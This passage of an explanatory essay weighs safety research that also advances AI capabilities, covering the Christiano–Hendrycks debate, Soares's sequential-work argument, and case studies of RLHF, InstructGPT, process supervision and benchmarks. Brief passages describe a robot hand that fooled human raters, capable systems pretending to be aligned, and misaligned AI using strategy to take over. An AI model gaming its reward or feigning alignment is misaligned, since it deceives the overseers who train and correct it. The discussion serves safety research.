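Outsiders can also be too quick to assume that somebody else will do the work. Tan used to drop projects when others said they planned to do them, but later decided this was a mistake, because the others might never start or might do a less useful version. Tan now avoids duplicating work only for an immediate and concrete reason.

Demand also changes, sometimes during a project. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracked the topics of safety papers across the field, not only at companies. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, which the study links to the deployment of chat models. Over the same period, interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, and agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically, fell from 17.6% to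 0.6%. The early percentages may be based on only a few dozen papers, but the change is large.

Delaney and colleagues placed agent foundations under safety by design, one of the areas they expected companies not to work on. In this case, low demand from companies was not evidence that others would do the research instead.

A topic can also become attractive to companies because safety research on it succeeds. Hendrycks says that if work on adversarial robustness became the best way to raise accuracy on ordinary images, many capabilities researchers would start working on it, and safety researchers should then move to something else. A project that passed this test when proposed might fail it by the time it was ready to publish.

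Companies also differ from one another. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers in the 2024 study. Delaney and colleagues suggest this may reflect its values and history more than commercial incentives. Anthropic also pioneered research on model organisms, and Tan described its alignment team as still pursuing the subject in November 2025, despite the general incentives against it. Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interactions between agents, even though the study included no papers on multi-agent safety.

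These differences affect the two versions of the question differently. If even one large company would use a result to build more capable models, the warning is justified. But if only one company would do the work anyway and would keep it secret, the project isn't redundant for the others, because publishing the result would give them something only that company had.

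## How much capability gain to accept for a gain in safety

Researchers have proposed three rules for deciding whether to run a project that is expected to make AI both safer and more capable. The *weighing rule* is to go ahead if the estimated safety benefit is larger than the estimated harm from faster AI progress. The *balance rule* is to go ahead if the project makes differential progress, meaning that it improves safety more than the capability gain alone would have. The *avoidance rule* is to turn down any project that would measurably advance capabilities, however much it would improve safety.

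The weighing rule needs an exchange rate between safety and speed. Paul Christiano, who did early work on training models from human feedback, has proposed a formula along these lines:

net benefit = safety progress − X × acceleration

Here X is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. The formula resembles the one for differential gain, which subtracts b times the change in capability. But b describes how safety scores rise as ordinary models improve, while X is a judgement about how much harm faster progress does.

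In the table, X is 1, b is 0.5, and each point of capability speeds up AI progress by one unit.

| Project | Safety gain | Capability gain | Weighing | Balance | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | accept (1) | accept (1) | accept |
| B | 10 | 1 | accept (9) | accept (9.5) | reject |
| C | 6 | 8 | reject (−2) | accept (2) | reject |
| D | 3 | 8 | reject (−5) | reject (−1) | reject |

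Project C has the same scores as a method in an earlier example, with a differential gain of 2, so it passes the balance rule. It fails the weighing rule because, with X at 1, the harm from acceleration outweighs the benefit of the 6 safety points. That result depends on the counterfactual effect. If companies would have made the same capability gain a few weeks later, the project causes almost no acceleration and would pass the weighing rule. Its differential gain would still be 2, because it is calculated from the finished model's scores.

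The AI Safety Book, a textbook by Hendrycks, recommends the balance rule and tells researchers to "aim to differentially accelerate safety". But Hendrycks defended something closer to avoidance in an argument with Christiano.

### The exchange between Christiano and Hendrycks

The argument took place in early 2023, in the comments under a transcript of an interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman had said that progress on capabilities had helped make AI systems safer, and vice versa. The dispute about the commercial value of honesty research came from the same discussion.

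Christiano disagreed with part of this. He worried most about AI systems that try to cause harm, and he thought the important factor for that risk was how safe a system is at a given level of capability. In his view, reaching that level sooner doesn't help, because the weaker systems wouldn't have killed anyone. He accepted that smarter systems make fewer dangerous mistakes, such as misreading a military situation, but he considered mistakes a small part of the potential harm.

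He also disagreed with safety researchers who want to avoid advancing capabilities at all. They would have to give up work on robustness and preference training, among other things. He thinks this would sacrifice realistic approaches to safety for small delays, and that the loss would far outweigh the benefit. If both took similar effort, he would rather have project B in the table, with 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capability, than project A, with 1 unit of safety and no capability.

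Christiano backed this up with a rough estimate. If a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Over ten years, 1% is about five weeks. But this is an average, and most of the acceleration could come from a few projects, which are the ones a screen is supposed to catch.

Another participant thought that safety researchers produce some of the most valuable ideas in the field, and gave Christiano's work on human feedback as an example. Christiano replied that most of these ideas make little difference to progress, because AI researchers gain more from spending money on bigger models than from clever designs. He thought that when people concerned about safety had sped up AI, they had mostly done it on purpose, above all by training GPT-3 at OpenAI. If he is right, a rule about side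 effects would not cover most of the acceleration these people caused.

Hendrycks agreed that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters. But he distinguished, as moral philosophers do, between what makes a decision right and the procedure people should use to make it. For example, speed limits are meant to make driving safe, and a fixed limit may do that better than asking each driver to judge what speed is safe.

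Hendrycks argued for a strict procedure because the effects of research are uncertain, companies have large incentives to build superhuman models, and competition adds to the pressure. Researchers are also prone to motivated reasoning, finding arguments for what they already want to do. As the field grows, more people will judge their own projects, and Hendrycks expected the line between safety and capabilities to wear away. He thought this had already happened at OpenAI, whose alignment team had developed the preference training behind ChatGPT, though Christiano blamed the publicity around ChatGPT's release. Hendrycks admitted that researchers wouldn't always meet the standard of minimal externalities, but he wanted stronger incentives for them to try.

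Christiano answered that the question should be quantitative. He had not seen a reasonable rough calculation that supported so much emphasis on externalities. He also thought the usual arguments for following a rule regardless of consequences mostly don't apply here.

He had more sympathy for a narrower rule against building bigger models sooner in order to study their safety problems. That work accelerates capabilities more, because the researchers are aiming to do so, and they could instead wait and study the bigger models when somebody else builds them. Refusing all work with capability side effects would rule out some of the most useful safety research.

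### When a strict rule helps

An example with invented numbers illustrates each side's worry. Suppose researchers are too optimistic about two projects. They estimate that each will do 4 units of harm by advancing capabilities, on the same scale as the safety benefit, but the true figure for each is 12.

| Project | Benefit | Estimated cost | True cost | True result of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
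| Small | 10 | 4 | 12 | −2 |
| Large | 30 | 4 | 12 | 18 |

A researcher who weighs benefits against harms approves both projects, since 10 and 30 are greater than 4. A researcher who follows the avoidance rule drops both. Avoidance prevents a loss of 2 on the small project but gives up a gain of 18 on the large one, so it is the better rule only if researchers propose more than nine small projects for every large one.

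This assumes that a researcher who drops a project does nothing else. Hendrycks believes there are plenty of useful topics with no capabilities externalities, so suppose the researcher can switch to a neutral project with a benefit of 8. Avoiding the small project then gains 10 (8 instead of −2), and avoiding the large one loses 10 (8 instead of 18). Avoidance is better overall if small projects outnumber large ones.

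Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much the neutral projects improve safety. Christiano expects useful safety work to solve problems that AI systems have today, which usually makes the systems more valuable too. If he's right, the neutral project might have a benefit of 1 or 2, and researchers who strictly avoided advancing capabilities would give up a lot of progress on safety.

A researcher could also keep the weighing rule and triple every estimate of harm. The small project would then fail, with a benefit of 10 against a harm of 12, and the large one would pass, with 30 against 12. Both answers are right, but only because the multiplier matches the size of the error. Researchers who knew about the multiplier could lower their estimates of harm to compensate. They may also exaggerate the benefit. If the large project's true benefit were 10 instead of the estimated 30, it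 would still pass and cause a net loss.

Avoidance relies less on a researcher's estimates when someone can measure the capability gain, but it still requires judgement. Hendrycks and Mazeika left boxes empty on their own x-risk sheets when they considered a side effect too small to matter, and a small set of test questions can miss a real gain. An optimistic researcher can get a project past a strict rule, just as they could a lenient one, by deciding that the capability gain is negligible.

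### Work that has to be done in sequence

Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk non-profit, objects to trading units of safety for units of capability at all. He occasionally hears researchers say that their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more. He thinks such work usually does more harm than good, because researchers can do only some alignment research in parallel and must do the rest in sequence.

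In his simplified model, alignment takes 25 years of sequential work, plus a lot of other work that many people can do in parallel, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 26 years away. One project completes 900 researcher-years of the parallel work but brings AGI two years closer. That leaves only 24 years for the sequential work, so nobody solves alignment in time.

The model has two conditions, and both have to hold:

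T ≥ s

n × T ≥ p

T is the number of years until AGI, s is the years of sequential work, n is the number of researchers and p is the researcher-years of parallel work. Hiring more people increases n, which helps only with the second condition, the one about parallel work. Treating safety progress as a single quantity hides this, because extra parallel work can't make up for a missing year of sequential work.

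Soares puts studies of how existing models behave closer to the parallel end, since many people can make such observations at once, and theoretical work closer to the sequential end. His example is general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of rethinking basic concepts. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation that learned the old framework but can recognize its limits. If alignment research needs three such generational changes, five years won't be enough, however many people join.

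Soares accepts some capability gains from alignment research. His post *Request* (2023) asks people to stop advancing AI capabilities, but he addresses it only to those who push the frontier directly and on purpose. He exempts alignment researchers who regretfully advance capabilities as a side effect, although he would make some of their trade-offs differently. He is also fairly positive about some theoretical research that might advance capabilities, as long as researchers don't publish large advances that would bring AGI much closer.

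One commenter on *Request* objected that nearly anyone who reads the post could decide that the exemption covers their own work. Soares admitted that some people will rationalise capabilities research as alignment research. Another commenter wanted researchers to settle such cases by measuring both safety and capability, and considered intuitions very unreliable in deep learning.

The sequential argument is also weaker against small side effects. In Soares's example, a project that brings AGI one month closer still leaves almost 26 years, which is enough. Nobody knows how much sequential work alignment needs, but if every length from 0 to 50 years were equally likely, losing one month would lower the chance of finishing in time by about 0.17 percentage points. A researcher can weigh that against the project's benefits. The argument then supports setting X higher and giving less credit for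 parallel work that isn't a bottleneck.

Some safety research may also delay AGI. A commenter on *Request* described a plan that brings AGI closer if it fails but has a 20% chance of giving regulators clear evidence of danger. If that evidence would delay AGI by a year, the expected delay is 2.4 months, which would outweigh a one-month acceleration. However, researchers are likely to overestimate their influence on regulators.

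The third reply is that AI systems could do the sequential work much faster than people. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny discuss this in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), although they don't answer Soares directly. They imagine thousands of AI systems or more, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed for several months. At that speed, 25 years of human thinking would take six months.

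This only helps if the systems can do the kind of work Soares has in mind. Greenblatt and Stastny warn that an AI trained with ordinary feedback might spend the equivalent of 30 years on a philosophical problem and make much less progress than people would. Experiments and human checks would also take calendar time, and thinking 50 times faster does not shorten a three-month experiment.

### What alignment researchers say

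Most alignment researchers appear to reject a strict ban on work that might advance capabilities. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports that about 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals.

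The first statement is too extreme to show which of the three rules people prefer, because almost any project has some probability of advancing capabilities. Hendrycks could reject the statement and still want researchers to keep externalities to a minimum. Someone who would accept a unit of capability only in exchange for 10 units of safety could also reject it. Sampling error matters less. With 100 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way, so a clear majority would still disagree.

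The respondents also have a stake in the answer, because a strict rule could block their own projects. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a post from the time of GPT-2, raised the same concern about an earlier consensus. Its author reported broad agreement that safety researchers in mainstream machine learning needn't worry much about side effects on capabilities, mainly because someone else would probably make the same advance within six months. The author mostly agreed and, after dropping ambitious capabilities projects, had always seen others do them soon afterwards.

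But the author knew of no thorough study of the question and suspected that motivated reasoning and groupthink might explain the consensus. He or she proposed that one to four people study it and write practical guidelines, continuing for up to two years if early results were promising. Christiano later complained about missing calculations, which suggests that the gap remained, although he was criticizing people who worry about externalities and the earlier author was criticizing those who don't.

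AE Studio also asked the researchers to predict how others would answer. They expected their colleagues to be considerably more hostile to capabilities than those colleagues actually were. A researcher who drops a project or keeps quiet about its side effects for fear of disapproval may therefore be misjudging the field.

### Deliberately improving skills that alignment research needs

In 2026 researchers argued about a harder case, in which a project's purpose is to improve capabilities. Some want to make AI systems better at skills such as philosophical reasoning and long-term strategy so that the systems can help with alignment.

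Greenblatt and Stastny expect people to gradually hand over nearly all safety work to AI systems. They think it would be safest to do this with the weakest systems that can manage the job, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing other goals. But a system that is good at programming may still be bad at judging vague arguments or anticipating new dangers. If developers have to wait for general progress to fix these weaknesses, they will hand over the work later and to a more dangerous system.

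They therefore want AI to become able to do all safety work sooner, relative to when it gains more dangerous abilities. One method is to train models on tasks such as forecasting, which require careful judgement but have answers that someone can eventually score. Another is to collect examples and feedback from human experts. Greenblatt and Stastny doubt that short-term commercial pressure will be enough to achieve this, because companies can make faster progress on tasks that are easy to check.

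They accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable, but they are much less keen on making AI more useful across the board. They say this would clearly speed up AI progress, and they consider it a poor use of effort in most circumstances.

Wei Dai (2026), in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, instead proposes making AI systems better at strategy. An AI that is good enough at strategy might realise that it is too dangerous for AI systems to build ever better AI systems before anyone knows how to align them, and could then help people arrange a pause. Dai had previously concentrated on philosophical skill but thinks strategy may be easier to improve, because the target is clearer and companies already train models in simpler kinds of strategy.

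Dai prefers this to having AI systems refuse to do capabilities research. A company could probably train the refusals away, whereas a system that advises people and argues for a pause isn't disobeying anyone. The plan depends on the systems being aligned, and Dai warns that being better at strategy would help misaligned ones take over. A commenter objected that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't get the world to coordinate, and that better advice may not change this.

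Hendrycks had ruled out this kind of project in 2023. He said researchers should measurably avoid externalities instead of pursuing particular general capabilities that they expect to reduce risk later. Both of Christiano's reasons for caution about building bigger models also seem at first to apply, because the researchers are aiming for a capability gain and could wait for companies to produce it. But waiting would defeat Greenblatt and Stastny's purpose, because they want the helpful skills to arrive before the dangerous ones.

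The LessWrong critic of this work, who also debated the redundancy argument, thinks the same weaknesses hold back both alignment research and AI research. Current models handle vague concepts badly and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer, so fixing these weaknesses for alignment could also speed up AI research. That would leave less time for work that AI can't speed up. The critic doubts, for example, that having AI systems from six months in the future would make it much easier for lobbyists to get AI safety laws passed. This is close to Soares's argument, with political work as the part that takes calendar time.

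The critic also thinks trust will be the larger obstacle. Even if a future model could do excellent alignment research, people would still need to know that it wasn't deceiving them. Working on alignment directly would then be at least as useful as making models better at philosophy, with less risk of speeding up AI. The defender replied that today's models are already aligned enough for ordinary capability gains to make them better research assistants, and said Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful than Opus 4.1. That comparison is evidence about experimental research, where people can check the results. It is weaker evidence about conceptual work, where the critic thinks trust matters most.

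The main reply to the critic is that some of these skills transfer very little. Questions about what is morally good, or what an AI system should ultimately aim for, can't be answered by predictions about the world alone. A model could get better at answering them without getting better at predicting which experiment will work.

The defender makes a similar argument about creativity. When a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and AI research, developers can have a model make a huge number of attempts and reward the rare one that contains a clever new idea. In philosophy, they can't reliably tell a clever idea from a confused one. Someone who wanted models to be more creative at AI research would therefore train them on checkable problems and have little use for a philosophy dataset. This shows that training on philosophy is an inefficient way to improve AI research,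 but a safety project that does it could still speed up capabilities somewhat.

Another commenter doubted that a model with the philosophical ability of a human expert would come up with the next major model design. Much progress in AI seems to depend on narrower skills, such as running large training systems. The critic answered that some of the biggest remaining problems, such as getting models to keep learning after training, may mainly require conceptual thinking.

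*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) offers some evidence on how separate the skills are. It combines three tests into one score. The largest, which counts for 60%, compares how models and experts rate arguments against positions in philosophy, AI risk and related subjects. Another checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to two claims both being true than to one of them being true. The third is the set of decision theory questions.

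Random guessing scores 0 on this index, and the researchers estimate that the best achievable score is about 91. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6. Scores for the companies' most capable models have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, which suggests that conceptual reasoning improves along with general capability. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the limit of the argument-rating test in about a year. If ordinary progress continues at that rate, a project to improve conceptual reasoning may bring the gains forward by only months.

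Yet scores on general tests and on this index don't match exactly. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash did better than their companies' other models on many general tests, but not on this index. That fits the defender's view that developers can improve one without the other. The evidence is weak, partly because Fable 5 refused some questions and the researchers substituted answers from Opus 5.

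Neither pattern shows what would happen if someone deliberately trained a model to reason better about philosophy. A more direct test would be to train a small model this way and measure its ability to do AI research before and after. A large improvement would support the critic, while little or no change would support the defender, at least for that training method and model size.

The critic is not certain that this work does more harm than good, but considers it an unnecessary risk when other work looks equally promising. The critic thinks researchers who go ahead should invite others to look for flaws in their plans, publicly if the idea is safe to share, and commit in advance to a policy for handling potentially dangerous findings.

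## Safety projects that ended up making AI more capable

Researchers can test a screen by applying it to past projects whose effects are now visible. People who argue about capabilities externalities most often cite preference training, the grading of individual reasoning steps, and difficult benchmarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed preference training as an example when they published their screens in 2022, after OpenAI had used it on GPT-3. If their screens flag preference training, that does not count as a successful prediction.

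### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems on goals that nobody could write as a formula. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does well, and normally needs a formula for the reward. A programmer who writes one for scrambling an egg will probably leave something out, and the system may then collect the reward without scrambling the egg properly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) warned that small errors in a goal can lead to dangerous behaviour, and presented the project as typical of the work of the company's safety team.

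Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second network learned to give each clip a reward that would explain the answers:

chance of preferring clip A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If the network assigns clip A a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The agent learned to maximize this predicted reward while people kept comparing new clips.

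The researchers tested the method on seven Atari games and eight tasks with simulated robots. They hid the real scores from the agents and used them only to measure the results. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. The Atari results were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, and in one game the agent never got past the first level. The method could also teach behaviors that had no score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour.

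None of these results measured safety. The closest thing to a safety finding was a failure that OpenAI described, in which a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the people comparing clips rewarded this. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

A reviewer who compared the project's effects on safety and general performance would have had little evidence to use. The project reported Atari scores, which Hendrycks and Mazeika give as an example of a capability measure, but no safety metric. Most of its agents did no better than ordinary ones, which would have looked reassuring. But the method mattered because it worked on tasks with no formula for scoring success, and the standard tests didn't show this because they all had one.

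A reviewer using the x-risk sheet would have flagged the project, since sequential decision-making is on the sheet's list of general goals. Asking about demand would have given a less clear answer. Christiano and colleagues hoped for practical applications, but Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. (RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of preference training.) A reviewer who asked companies at the time might have concluded that nobody wanted the method.

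### InstructGPT

Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word on web pages. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called that goal misaligned because users want a model that follows instructions helpfully and safely. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the models' answers. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples. They then trained a reward network on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the network scored highly.

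The resulting models, called InstructGPT, did better than GPT-3 on several safety metrics. On tasks such as summarising a text, they made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked for respectful ones. But they were no less biased than GPT-3, and they were much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic answers.

At first the training also lowered scores on public benchmarks for reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original word prediction back into the training. InstructGPT then scored higher than GPT-3 on the common-sense benchmark but still lower on translation and two reading benchmarks. A reviewer using those benchmarks would have seen safety rise while capability stayed about the same or fell slightly. InstructGPT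 would have passed the lenient version of the test and probably come close to passing the strict one.

Human raters saw a much larger change. They preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

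The 2017 formula converts these percentages into reward differences of about 1.7 without the examples and 0.9 with them, so a better prompt closed roughly half of the gap. Much of the improvement therefore came from making GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. But Hendrycks counts helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities, so by his list the externality was large, even though it did not show up in the public tests.

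The other screens would have shown the risk more clearly. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but Ren and colleagues later found that scores on this benchmark correlate strongly with general capability. Companies also had an obvious reason to want the result. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

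### ChatGPT and the dispute over its effects

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and let people use it for free (OpenAI, 2022). It had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, adding conversations in which contractors played both the user and the assistant. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and the bank's analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

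Christiano defended preference training that same month, though he had never expected it to solve alignment. He wanted to study more ambitious methods, such as debate between AI systems, which also need a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Nobody could test those methods until the basic version worked. He also thought that building it would show which predicted failures were real, and that researchers would struggle to interest others in its deeper flaws before anyone had tried it.

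He considered the harm small. He thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted preference training once it mattered commercially. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, had sped up AI progress over that period by a few tenths of a percent, or a few days. Holding the method back might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then rush more abruptly.

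A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that preference training was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and added about $10 billion of investment in AI. The critic also argued that the method would not have appeared soon anyway, because more than two years had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the only other leading laboratory with its own version was Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI.

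The claim about the difference between the models is too strong. OpenAI started from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022, and Christiano said this underlying model was far better than GPT-3. He gave more weight to the chat format, free access and the public's surprise at how much language models had already improved.

Two models that OpenAI released in 2022 offer a better comparison. According to a description quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, text-davinci-002 learned from human-written examples and highly rated answers, while text-davinci-003 used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest gains. One commenter found the newer generation much better at dialogue. The two models may have had different pretraining data, so the training method may not explain the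 whole difference.

The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that the critic considered it commercially unviable. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning. If so, the simpler method was a poor substitute for reinforcement learning where a company most feared embarrassment. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without preference training did not.

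Once the two sides put numbers on the acceleration, they disagreed less than it had seemed. The critic estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large technology companies. An extra $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano accepted the figure once he understood how broadly the critic was counting.

| Estimate | How much sooner AGI arrives |
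|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | a few days |
| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The critic, for ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

The critic's figure is higher partly because money that companies spend directly on pursuing AGI speeds up its arrival more than ordinary AI investment does. The critic also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to preference training, which would make that share at least 4 to 8 weeks. All these figures are guesses, but neither side thought the work had brought AGI years closer.

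The effect of increased competition is harder to express in weeks. The critic worried that large companies would be less careful than the existing laboratories and would make regulation harder to pass. Another commenter expected regulation to become easier to pass, because big companies often favour rules that burden smaller rivals and an alarmed public may demand regulation. In his argument with Hendrycks, Christiano said that Anthropic had trained an assistant very similar to ChatGPT long before ChatGPT's release and had used it for research without publicity. Much of the race may therefore have resulted from how OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT, a decision that a screen for research projects would not have covered.

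Another commenter objected to Christiano's defence, arguing that his work achieved nothing if others would have developed preference training anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that most research has its effect by making things happen sooner. Earlier preference training gives safety researchers more time to build on it, and that benefit has to be weighed against the earlier capability gain.

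The benefit was smaller than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He called this the strongest argument that the early work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for someone else to develop preference training and studied other things in the meantime.

### Grading each step of reasoning

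A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through bad reasoning, for instance by making two mistakes that cancel out. *Outcome supervision* checks only the final answer, so it rewards such a solution. *Process supervision* grades each step, so it rewards the model for reasoning in a way that people approve of.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) described process supervision, which grades each step of a model's reasoning, as inherently safer than rewarding only outcomes. In the worst case, it argued, a model rewarded only for outcomes could learn to exploit the reward and become misaligned. Graded steps should also be easier for people to read and check.

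Researchers at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They used the labels to train a reward model, which estimates the chance that each step is correct. They multiplied these chances to score a whole solution. A ten-step solution in which every step has a 99% chance of being correct scores 0.90. If the chance for one step drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.18.

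They then had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. This method solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. They also tried 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams that the model could not have seen in pretraining. Process supervision got 72.9% right, outcome supervision 63.8%, and choosing the most common answer 61.3%.

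The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by training small models on identical solutions. Process supervision performed better at every amount of data. An earlier study had found no difference in final accuracy on easier school mathematics, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to that study's smaller number of labels.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" claims that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, but the researchers measured only the gain in performance and assumed that the method was safer. They checked whether the answers chosen by the reward model were correct. They never used the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they didn't test whether such training would make a model easier to oversee or less likely to exploit its reward.

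The capability gain was intended, since making models better at mathematics was also one of the project's aims from the start. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) announced a new record in mathematical problem solving before it mentioned alignment. Gizbot's *ChatGPT Was a Happy Accident* quotes Lightman as saying that his team wanted to make models better at mathematical reasoning, "which at the time they weren't very good at".

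Nearly every screen would have flagged the project. It had no safety metric to weigh against its gain in mathematics, and mathematics tests are among the 12 that Ren and colleagues used to measure general capability. The x-risk sheet lists reasoning as a general goal. A company would plainly want the result, and other researchers had already compared process supervision with outcome supervision. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) later listed process supervision among techniques that make finished models more capable, and put its improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%.

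The project's contribution to later reasoning models is less certain. OpenAI named three of the paper's four primary authors (Lightman, Kosaraju and Karl Cobbe) among the foundational contributors to o1, its first reasoning model. They presumably brought what they had learned, but their involvement doesn't show that OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding individual steps. Noam Brown, who also contributed to o1, said in an interview published by Sequoia Capital that the model followed years of research, much of which had not worked.

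Other developers tried both kinds of reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had a model write a group of solutions to each problem and compared each solution's reward with the rest of the group:

adjusted reward = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of four solutions are correct and score 1, and the other two score 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are +1 for the correct solutions and −1 for the others. With outcome supervision, every word of a solution gets the same adjusted reward, so if nine good steps are followed by a mistake that makes the answer wrong, all ten steps get −1. Process supervision gives each step its own reward.

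However, *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards only final answers, and that scores for individual steps are often noisy. Cost probably matters too, since a computer can check the final answer to a MATH problem, while Lightman and colleagues had to pay people to label the steps.

If o1 followed the same pattern, the safety idea contributed less to reasoning models than people usually assume, and companies built them mostly with the kind of reward that the safety argument warned about. The idea's counterfactual effect on capabilities would then be small. *The case for a negative alignment tax* would also lose its second example, because it credits step-by-step rewards for o1's resistance to jailbreaks.

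### Benchmarks that became targets

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues wrote GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, for research on scalable oversight. This research needs questions with known answers that the person supervising the AI can't work out or look up. Experts answered 65% of the questions in their own subject correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even with unrestricted access to the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. A researcher can ask one of these non-experts to supervise a model, then check whether the non-expert accepted the right answers.

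Companies soon used the GPQA questions simply to measure models' scientific ability, so a high score no longer showed whether anyone could supervise the model. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it advertised that the model had beaten experts with doctorates on the benchmark.

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam. They wanted a test that the best models could not already pass, so that researchers and policymakers could follow progress. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

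The increase in scores is real but somewhat exaggerated. Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools, while the models in the original test could not. The test's makers had also tried each question on leading models and dropped the ones those models answered correctly. This made those models' scores lower than they would have been on equally hard questions chosen another way, so some of the rise would have appeared with any new model, even one that was no more capable.

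A rising score also doesn't show that the test caused the improvement. A benchmark can speed up progress on a skill by giving developers a goal to compete over, showing them which changes work, or supplying training problems. But models have improved on many tests at once. Cooper and colleagues published their index of conceptual reasoning in August 2026, and scores on it had been rising since late 2024. Developers could hardly have been targeting the index before it existed, although some of its questions may have circulated earlier.

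The clearest evidence that a benchmark can help capability research comes from MATH, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained their reward models on about 12,000 of its problems, including 4,500 from the test set, which left only 500 for testing. MATH gave them a goal, a large supply of hard problems, and answers that a computer could check. Without it, they would have needed another set of problems, which might have taken some months to collect. OpenAI could probably have collected one, since it had already made an easier set, GSM8K.

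Benchmarks can also lead developers to work on skills that turn out to matter less. Public language tests favour classification and question-answering because a computer can score them easily. Ouyang and colleagues found that these tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers did with its models, while 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. They also trained two versions of GPT-3 on large collections of public test tasks, and raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the two versions 78% and 79% of the time.

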